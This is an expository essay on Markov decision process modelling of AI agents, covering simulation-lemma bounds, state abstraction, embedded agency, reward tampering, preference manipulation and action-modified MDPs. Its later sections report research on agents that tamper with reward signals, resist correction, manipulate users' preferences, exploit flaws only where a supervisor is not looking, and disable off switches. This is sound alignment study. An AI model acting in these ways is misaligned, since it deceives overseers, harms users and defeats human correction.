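The simulation lemma answers this question for two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$. Let $P$ and $R$ be the true transition probabilities and rewards, and $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ those of the model. Define

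$$e_R = \max_{s,a} |\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|, \qquad e_P = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} |\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)|.$$

So $e_R$ is the largest error in any reward, and $e_P$ is the largest total error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, known as the L1 error. An $e_P$ of 0.01 means that the model puts at most half a percentage point of probability on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no value can exceed $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The lemma, in the form given in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), is that for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $s$,

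$$|\hat V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

The first term adds up the reward errors over time. In the second, each step misplaces up to $e_P/2$ of the probability, and each such mistake changes the value by at most $V_{\max}$.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are exactly right and $e_P = 0.01$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $V_{\max}$ is 10 and the bound is $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 10 / 0.2 = 0.45$, or 4.5 per cent of the range of possible values. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\max}$ is 100 and the bound is 49.5, or 49.5 per cent of the range. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the bound is uninformative because it is about five times the range.

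Part of this growth comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual derivation lets the model misplace a fresh $e_P/2$ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead track how much the true and modelled distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1 - e_P/2)^t$, which shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

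$$|\hat V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P/2)}.$$

| Discount factor | Original bound, share of value range | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 499.5% | 83.3% |

*(Both bounds with $e_R = 0$ and $e_P = 0.01$.)*

No better bound is possible from the same information, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of MDPs with exactly this error. In one, the agent earns 1 on every step forever. In the other, it has a chance of $e_P/2$ on each step of falling into a state where it earns 0 forever. For example, the model of a long-running agent could leave out a one-in-200 chance per step that the agent deletes something it can't restore. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 100 under the model, but the true value is 66.9. The agent has about a 61 per cent chance of still earning reward after 100 steps,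 and less than a 1 per cent chance after 1,000.

The longer the agent runs, the more accurate the model has to be. To keep Lobel and Parr's bound under 5 per cent of the range, $e_P$ must be no more than about 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0001 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Such accuracy is hard to establish from logs, because it takes about 600 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one instance of a failure that happens once in 200 steps.

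But the typical error may be far smaller than the bound. Suppose an agent in the zero-reward state has an even chance of recovering on each step, and the model gets this probability right but still omits the original failure. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the true value is about 99, so the model is off by 1 per cent rather than 33, although $e_P$ is still 0.01. The bound depends on the size of the largest transition error, not on whether the agent can recover from it.

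It also counts errors in states that the agent never visits. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version that leaves these errors out by using the distance between the two distributions over whole trajectories. But that version needs a separate calculation for each policy, and a policy changed by training may visit different states.

The lemma compares the value of one policy in two MDPs, but a designer often wants to know how good the model's optimal policy will be in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the regret of that policy is at most twice the lemma's bound. The lemma also assumes that the true process is Markov in the chosen states. If it isn't, we can treat the whole history as the state in both MDPs and let the model ignore most of it. Then $e_P$ is the largest error in the model's predictions after any history. In the bug example,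 $e_P$ approaches 0.8 because after many failures the true chance of success is close to 0.1, while the model still predicts 0.5.

### Merging states

State abstraction means treating several states, or histories, as one. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, show why it is needed with the example of an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The problem has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. Many of these states differ in ways that don't affect whether the battery will run out, so a safety analysis can merge them. On several standard benchmarks, their method produced small abstractions whose policies were close to optimal in the original problem. The method currently has to analyse the full MDP first, but abstractions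 from small versions of a problem often worked on larger ones too.

The safest rule is to merge two states only if every action gives the same rewards in both and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. The merged process is then itself an MDP. Hutter proves that a weaker condition is enough: each action must have nearly the same optimal value throughout a group, where the optimal value of an action is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. If these values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ within every group, we can build an MDP on the groups whose optimal policy has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the original process. This holds even if the merged process is far from Markov.

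Hutter's example merges four states into two groups, one with high value and one with low. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the high-value states are each worth about 5.26 and the low-value states about 4.74. One low-value state earns nothing and always leads to the high group. The other leads there only half the time, but earns an immediate reward of about 0.24, which exactly makes up the difference. Someone who knows only that the agent is in the low group can't tell whether its chance of moving up is 0.5 or 1. Merging the states therefore makes the next state much harder to predict without making the agent's choice of actions any worse.

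Even when two states have the same best action, merging them can make a worse action look better. In another of Hutter's examples, action $\alpha$ earns 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while action $\beta$ earns 0 and 1/2. With a low discount factor, $\alpha$ is best in both states. But $\alpha$ always leads to state 0, and $\beta$ leads to either state with equal probability. If we merge the two states and estimate rewards from long runs of each action, $\alpha$ averages 1/6 and $\beta$ averages 1/4, so $\beta$ looks better in the merged model. These averages depend on the policy that produced the data, so a model fitted to one policy's logs can be inaccurate for another policy, even with unlimited data.

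Hutter also proves that a finite MDP is enough for any process at all. For a regret of at most $\varepsilon'$ with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of states need not exceed

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerated regret of 1 (a tenth of the value range), this is 9 million states. With ten actions it is about $6 \times 10^{34}$. The construction groups histories by their optimal action values, so whoever uses it must already have solved the problem. Hutter's hope is that a learning algorithm could find such a grouping without knowing those values in advance. He also suggests that the results may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs often work well where the Markov property fails.

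In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) measure the loss that merging causes in language models. Their controller uses only a few features extracted from a model's internal activations to decide whether the model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. They split the controller's excess loss into the part due to missing information, the part due to restrictions on its decision rules and the part due to imperfect fitting, which is the only part that better training can reduce.

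In a case Li and Shen picked to illustrate the problem, two requests governed by the same policy text looked identical to a controller with two on/off features. One asked for things like an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other for fabricated documentation. Choosing the best response to each would have given an average loss of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on human ratings. The best single response to both was refusal, with a loss of 0.31. Across 96 test cases with the small language model SmolLM2, the information gap was 0.117 with one set of features and 0.108 with another.

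Checking merges two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose helping and asking are tied for best in one case, asking and refusing in another, and helping and refusing in a third. Any two of these cases share a best response, but no response is best in all three.

### Four ways to model a language-model agent

Researchers divide the behavior of a language-model agent into states and actions in several ways.

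| Model | State | One action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-level | The prompt | The whole answer | The run ends |
| Token-level | All text so far | One token | The token joins the text |
| Tool-level | The agent's surroundings, partly hidden | One message or tool call | The tool returns a result |
| Thought MDP | The surroundings plus a thought state | A thought or an outside action | Either the thoughts or the surroundings change |

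The answer-level model leaves out everything that happens while the language model is writing. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that a preference model for complete answers gives no preferences between partial ones. We can't use such a model to tell whether a rejected answer was already going wrong in its first line, which someone who wanted to interrupt the answer would need to know.

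Researchers disagree about how much the token-level model adds. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for it on the grounds that language models generate text one token at a time and that rewards for individual tokens help training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) treats the two models as statistically identical, with the token sequence as one composite action. These positions are compatible because, if only the complete answer earns a reward, treating it as one action loses no information needed to rank answers.

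Splitting an answer's reward among its tokens doesn't change how answers rank, as long as the token rewards add up to the same total. The split can, however, indicate which part of an answer earned the score, which the training algorithm can use. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that developers typically reward whole answers or turns.

The token-level model treats the whole history as the state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that all the randomness is in the policy. The transition error $e_P$ is therefore exactly zero, but this doesn't show that the model is accurate about the world outside the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible continuations of ten tokens, so what the model learns from one text carries over to another only if the network generalises. The choice of step also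 changes what a discount factor means. At 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives after 1,000 tokens is discounted to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original value.

When an agent uses tools, some of the text in its transcript comes from outside the language model. *Agent Lightning* (2025) models such agents with a POMDP in which each action is the entire output of one call to the language model. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) models similar agents with an MDP whose state is the transcript so far. Both are legitimate, but the MDP averages over facts the agent hasn't seen. For example, two code repositories can produce the same transcript up to some point and then give different results for the same command. The POMDP includes these hidden facts in its state, though in practice nobody can write that state down.

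Tool-level models also leave out what happens within a step. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent writes its chain of thought and then its action within one step, so a long deliberation and a short one each count as one time step. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) models both levels, with one policy for turns and another for the tokens within them.

The formalism sometimes has little influence on training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) defines a POMDP with a discount factor but trains on the final reward alone. Its agents learn in environments simulated by a language model, and any difference between simulated and real tool results is a transition error of the kind the simulation lemma covers.

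### Thinking as an action

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) extends the MDP so that thinking takes time. At each step the agent chooses either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes only the agent's thought state and earns no reward.

They prove that an optimal policy in such an MDP never thinks, provided that rewards are never negative and the agent can always reach a positive one. If a policy thinks for $k$ steps before acting, its value is $\gamma^k$ times the value it has once it acts, so it would do better to take the same action straight away. An optimal policy already specifies the right action for every state, so thinking can't improve its choice.

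Thinking can still emerge during training, because the starting policy is not optimal. Hanna and Corrado use a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the far end and two thought states. The initial policy walks towards the reward in one thought state and away from it in the other. They then apply policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to the action with the highest value under the current policy. After one round, the agent first changes its thought state and then walks to the reward. After four rounds it no longer thinks when it is close to the reward, and after ten it never thinks. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a thought reduces the value that follows by a tenth, so it is worthwhile only if the behavior it leads to is at least 11 per cent more valuable than the current behavior.

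Language models trained with reinforcement learning write long chains of thought, which a prediction based on the optimal policy would miss. The thought MDP is also limited, because it assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. Hanna and Corrado consider this assumption reasonable for text generation and board games but not for driving.

### The debate about finite MDPs in AI safety

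Safety researchers often start from an MDP. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) use one as their standard model of a single agent, switch to a POMDP when the agent can't see the full state, and use a Markov game when several agents interact. A forum discussion, *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, is about whether finite MDPs should have this role in thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

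The opening post argues that the main benefit of using a finite number of states is that an agent can store a value for each one and avoid evaluating the same plan twice. But the author expects an advanced agent to succeed largely because it never considers most plans even once. If a neural network estimates the values, most of the sophisticated computation may happen inside the network, and it isn't clear that picturing an agent moving between states helps us understand it. The author suggests taking the whole history as the state and assuming that the agent has efficient heuristics for planning. The author objects to the finite number of states, not to the Markov property, and calls the argument small and "very disputable".

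One commenter defends finite MDPs as a starting point because regret bounds, which limit how much reward a learning agent loses, are easier to prove for them, and some of the proofs extend to continuous states. The commenter adds that an algorithm could learn a map from histories to a finite set of states, as long as it can work with approximate models. The post's author doubts that regret bounds are realistic for AGI, because no action in the real world can be fully undone. The commenter answers that some bounds need only certain actions to be approximately recoverable, and that an algorithm that fails even in the easy case is a poor candidate. Another participant had used MDPs to study instrumental convergence, the tendency of many goals to favor the same means, such as acquiring resources. Starting with more complex environments would have taken that researcher a lot of time for little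 benefit.

Current practice with language models is closer to the post's proposal, since the state is usually the transcript and a network supplies the heuristics. Finite MDPs are still useful for proofs, because a theorem about them can show that a problem is possible, or that an argument fails even under favorable assumptions. To predict a deployed agent's behavior from such a theorem, a researcher also has to say which histories count as the same state and how much error results from treating them that way.

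### Testing a proposed state

A direct test of a supposed state is whether adding history to it improves predictions of what happens next. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turn this into a formal statistical test. They start with the latest observation as the state and add earlier observations and actions one step at a time until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test still rejects it after many steps, they recommend a POMDP or another non-Markov model.

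*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1. One algorithm predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the score is the share of the remaining error that two earlier steps can remove. Mysore tried it on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. With positions and velocities both visible, the score was 0 and the agent earned the full reward of 500. With the velocities hidden, the score rose to 0.42 and the reward fell to 43. Giving the policy the two previous observations brought the reward back to 500.

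The score is not always reliable. Mysore added time-correlated noise to six simulated tasks and tested 16 combinations of task and training algorithm. As the correlation increased, the score rose in seven combinations and fell in eight, apparently because the first algorithm used to compute the score was flexible enough to absorb the pattern in the noise. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is complete. The score also depends on the policy that generated the logs. With the velocities hidden, it was 0.42 for a trained policy but only 0.002 for a random one, so the logs should come from the policy whose behavior we want to predict.

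For a coding agent, the proposed state might be the current files, the latest test output and the number of attempts left. An experimenter would train one predictor on this state and the next action, and another on the same information plus the earlier transcript. Both would predict tool results and rewards in runs neither had seen. If the transcript improves the predictions, the state is incomplete. Hutter's four-state example shows that an incomplete state may still be good enough for choosing actions, so the experimenter should also train policies with and without the extra history and compare their returns.

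The bug example needs only a simple version of the test. In 200 runs of an agent that always repairs, about 100 first attempts fail. The two-state model predicts that about 50 of the second attempts will succeed, while the mixture of easy and hard bugs predicts about 18.

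## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

An MDP or POMDP also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its environment, no matter how a designer defines the states. The environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards, and the agent affects the environment only through its actions.

The boundary between agent and environment is clear for a program that plays chess or Go. The rules fix the legal moves, what each move does to the board and who has won. No sequence of moves can rewrite the program, erase its memory or turn a loss into a win. But this is because of how engineers connected the program to the game. An agent that plays chess by running commands on a computer may be able to edit the file that stores the position.

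A coding agent is embedded, meaning that it is physically part of the world it acts on, so events in that world can change its body, code and reward channel. It keeps notes in files that other programs can change. It may be able to edit its own instructions, start copies of itself or fill the disk it needs to keep running. The grader may run on the same machine. The people who rate its work read what it writes, and that can change what they want.

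The mathematics doesn't determine where the boundary between agent and environment lies. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out, agents and environments have the same form, and swapping the actions and observations turns every agent into an environment. The designer decides what counts as the agent, and predictions can depend on that decision.

An agent's environment can serve as part of its memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study artifacts, which are observations that guarantee the agent saw something else earlier, as a folded page corner shows a reader that she has been there before. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation. They also trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An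 agent with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. A visible shortest path also gives directions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, but they also found evidence of that effect with paths that formed during the interaction. Counting an agent's parameters can therefore understate the memory available to it.

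### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, and it has the cleanest possible boundary. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step $k$ of a run that ends at step $m$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

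The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. It runs on a universal computer $U$, takes the agent's actions as input, and prints observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum covers every program that would print exactly these observations and rewards in reply to these actions. Each program has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima add up the weighted rewards over everything the environment might return, assuming AIXI takes the best action at every later step. The $\arg\max$ then picks the action with the highest weighted total.

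Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI or another agent like it. AIXI also assumes that it will still be choosing the best action at step $m$. It could learn that a command deletes files, but it has no hypothesis in which the command deletes AIXI. The closest hypothesis is a program that prints zero rewards from then on, whatever AIXI does.

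### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

An obvious repair is to let the hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this variant, which they call joint AIXI. Its beliefs are a universal distribution $\xi_U$ over whole sequences of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. After a history $h$, joint AIXI predicts the percept $e$ that would follow action $a$ by ordinary conditioning:

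$$\xi_U(e \mid h, a) = \frac{\xi_U(h\,a\,e)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}.$$

Joint AIXI treats the agent's own action as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In the first, the agent chooses A with probability 0.9 and A gives a reward of 1. In the second, the agent chooses A with probability 0.1 and A gives no reward. Conditioning on A raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9 from A. An agent that learned only from percepts would expect 0.5. Philosophers call joint AIXI's way of reasoning evidential decision theory.

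Joint AIXI's history includes its own actions, and choosing the best action is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. The process that generates the history is therefore not among those hypotheses, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their main negative result concerns an environment in which the reward at each step equals the action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives tends to zero. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it. For some such sequence, the universal distribution's probability for the copied bit falls short of 1 by some fixed amount infinitely often. These probabilities multiply, so if the probability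 were 0.9 on fifty occasions, they alone would reduce the probability of the whole run to about 0.005.

Ordinary AIXI's distribution does not have this problem, because the copying rule is one of its programs and never loses its weight. So no fixed constant factor limits how far joint AIXI's probabilities can fall below ordinary AIXI's across all histories. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that there is no such limit in the other direction either.

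Rescaling the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 removes much of the failure. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. With it, joint AIXI learns to predict every computable deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

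They could not establish that joint AIXI fails when it picks its own actions. The action sequence that makes prediction fail has to be uncomputable. In the copying environment, an agent does best by always choosing 1, and the universal distribution easily learns that history. So they have proved that prediction fails under adversarially chosen actions, but not that joint AIXI behaves badly in reasonable environments. None of their theorems covers damage to the agent's hardware or changes to its code.

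Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, calling it excellent and perhaps underappreciated. It gives the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves use the oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then include agents like itself. The approach still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat its own improvement.

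In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else, and so can reason about copies of themselves. Suppose two copies each get a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy as a separate part of the environment defects, because defecting gets it more whatever the copy does, and both end up with 1. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. This matters for AI systems because developers can run many instances of one model.

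### Four problems, and a model with no boundary

Demski and Garrabrant divide the theory of embedded agents into four areas, which they regard as parts of one problem. One area, decision theory, concerns how an agent can compare actions when its choice is a fact about the world. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars or 10, and knows enough about itself to be certain that it will take the 5. The probability of taking the 10 is then zero, so conditioning on it means dividing by zero. An agent that acts on proofs may take the 5 because it has proved that taking the 10 would yield nothing. The proof is valid because any statement of the form "if I take the 10, then..." is true of an agent that takes the 5.

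Work on embedded world-models deals with agents that are smaller than the world and so can't store even one complete hypothesis about it. Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build a more capable successor, or improve itself, without losing the original goals. Subsystem alignment concerns parts of an agent that start to pursue goals of their own, such as a subroutine that is meant to make money for some purpose but works against that purpose.

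Orseau and Ring's alternative, space-time embedded intelligence, removes the boundary between agent and environment. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it, the environment produces a new agent, both program and hardware, at every step, with a probability $\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})$ that depends on all the agents so far. The optimal agent is the starting program, up to some maximum length, whose sequence of successors has the highest expected discounted utility. This model drops AIXI's assumptions of perfect memory, vast computing power and no self-modification, which *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists as unrealistic.

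But $\rho$ must now describe how the whole universe affects the agent, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. In their most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

### When the agent can alter its reward

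*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) takes a narrower approach. It keeps the MDP's steps and actions but puts the program that computes the reward inside the environment. An agent can then tamper with the program or its input. In the bug example, editing the test changes part of the grader. Hard-coding the expected answer exploits the grader without changing it, so Everitt and colleagues would not count that as tampering.

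An invented example shows what difference the agent's objective makes. A sorting robot runs for 100 steps, and its rewards are not discounted. A program uses camera images to give the robot a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and sorting honestly earns 0.8 per step. The robot can instead spend two steps rewriting the program so that it always gives 1, or two steps taping a picture of a well-sorted shelf over the camera. After either change, the robot stops sorting.

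| Plan | Signal received | Original program applied to the images | Original program applied to the real shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort honestly | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Rewrite the program | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 98 | 98 | 0 |

An agent that values the signal does equally well with either form of tampering. An agent that scores its plans with the original program has no reason to rewrite that program, but it will still cover the camera. Only an agent that values the state of the shelf sorts honestly. In a ten-step run, tampering and honest work both earn a signal of 8, so a designer who tested only short runs might never see tampering.

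A model with a clean boundary leaves out the last two rows, so it predicts 80 for both the signal and the shelf. For an agent that values the signal, that prediction is 18 too low for the signal and 80 too high for the shelf. A designer who monitors only the signal would see better performance than expected. An experimenter could test the boundary by running the same agent twice, first with the reward program and camera within its reach and then with them out of reach, and having a person inspect the shelf each time. If the gap between signal and shelf is larger when the agent has access, the clean boundary is a bad approximation for that agent.

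Everitt and colleagues study several objectives in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function's initial settings give a point for each rock and take one away for each diamond. Visiting the user corrects the settings, and the agent can also flip them itself.

| What the agent optimises | What its best policy does |
|---|---|
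| The signal, whatever produces it | Makes rocks and diamonds both score, then collects both |
| Its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, as if later changes would not affect its actions | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| The intended reward function, which it has to infer | Visits the user early and collects diamonds |

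An agent that scores plans with its present reward function has no reason to raise the signal, but in the second row this scoring also gives the agent a reason to resist correction. The agent in the third row accepts correction because it plans as though it will keep pursuing its present goal. The agent in the fourth row seeks correction if it knows that the user's updates are trustworthy, but it may ignore a correction it needs if its assumptions about how users give feedback are wrong.

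The results for the second and third rows also depend on the reward function not directly affecting the rest of the world. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent may have a reason to change it to look more cooperative.

Valuing the real shelf is harder than valuing the signal, because the agent never has direct access to the shelf. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hibbard to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that has covered its camera still believes the shelf is unsorted, so covering the camera earns it no reward. The proposal works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and if the observations sometimes reveal progress on the task.

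All of these results concern the objective and the policies that are best for it. The causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use can rule out a reason to tamper but can't show that one exists. It takes experiments to find out whether a trained network acts on such a reason, and researchers have since tested this with a language model.

### When the agent can change what people want

When people supply the reward, an agent can also raise its score by changing those people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP with a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state (including preferences, beliefs and emotions). Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$.

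In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. Once the content has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy content for ten steps earns −100 once and 100 nine times, a total of 800. Doing nothing for ten steps earns 100. By Bob's original standards, the conspiracy content is worth −1,000 in total. If we modelled his preferences as fixed, we would predict that the system does nothing.

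Doing nothing is better over a horizon of two steps (20 to 0), but influencing Bob is better over three (100 to 30). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. Influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it. But a short horizon is not a reliable remedy, because clickbait can be the best choice for a system that looks one step ahead, while a system with a longer horizon would account for the resulting loss of trust.

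They compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he will get conspiracies forever. Judging by final preferences gives the system even more reason to change them. They consider the usual training on human feedback similar, since people rate a response after reading it and flattery may improve their rating. Under a more cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

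A better formula may not exist. Carroll and colleagues describe a personal trainer app that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. While tired, she doesn't want the nudges, but once energised she is glad to have the app nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has the same states, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but no rule based only on the mathematical structure can distinguish the two cases.

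### When the executed action is not the chosen one

The boundary can also fail when the action executed differs from the one the policy selected. A supervisor may block a command, or a damaged motor may carry it out incorrectly. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the MDP, which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a modified-action MDP, it can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. *Discovering Agents* (2022) represents the same situation as a causal graph with separate variables for the chosen and executed actions.

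How an agent responds to interference with its actions depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of each action assuming the agent will be free to take the best action next, so it learns the policy that would be optimal if nobody interfered. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favor those that earn more reward, so they take interference into account. Sarsa estimates values from the agent's next action, which can mean either the action the policy selected or the action that took place. The first version, virtual Sarsa, also ignores interference. The second, empirical Sarsa, allows for interference at later steps but not at the present one.

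Langlois and Everitt tested this in a task where the agent first chooses between simulation and reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. The agent receives a reward of 0 for completing the task in simulation and 2 for completing it in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent receives −3. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column follows from the rules of the task.

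| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that completed the task honestly in both places would earn 1.8. The agent that maximised reward behaved well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, since they make the flaw obvious.

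In a second test, the agents that ignored interference left an off switch alone, but they also drank whisky that made their later movements erratic. The agents that took interference into account avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. Whether a reinforcement learner will resist being switched off therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. The four algorithms do not include the policy-gradient methods common in language-model training, so we can't infer from these results how a language model would behave.

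### Would a larger MDP solve the problem?

A defender of MDPs can reply that all these cases fit into a larger state. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that for an agent that acts in the wider world, the state could be that of the entire universe. It would include the agent's hardware, the reward program and the people who give feedback.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this reply in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. If the outside world affects the agent's internal state only through its inputs, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a POMDP with infinitely many states. So embedding alone does not rule out a reward-based model. But the condition is strict, and a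 coding agent fails it if another process can overwrite its memory through a route the designer hasn't counted as an input. They also prove that the agent's finite internal state prevents it from producing some behavior, which may include the optimal policy of the larger model.

Enlarging the state doesn't identify which part of it is the reward program. Everitt and colleagues note that a standard MDP isn't enough to determine whether the agent has tampered with its reward function, because this depends on which part of the environment counts as that function and on what the designer intended. In the sorting example, the designer of a larger MDP still has to choose whether it rewards the agent for the signal or for the state of the shelf.

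The same is true of preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule that scores whole histories, including changes in $\theta$, some MDP has the same optimal policies. Their construction puts the history in the state and gives the whole score as reward at the end. But the designer has to supply the rule, which determines whether the system should convert Bob. If the designer just adds $\theta$ to the state and rewards Bob's current ratings, converting him is still optimal.

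Modified actions cause a different difficulty. In the supervisor's task, exploiting the flaw in reality earns 3 under one policy and leads to an abort under another, even with the same state and chosen action. Langlois and Everitt point out that an ordinary state transition can't express this dependence on the policy. A designer could treat the choice of a whole policy as a single action at the start. This gives a valid MDP, but one with only one step, so the Bellman equation no longer helps to find a good policy.

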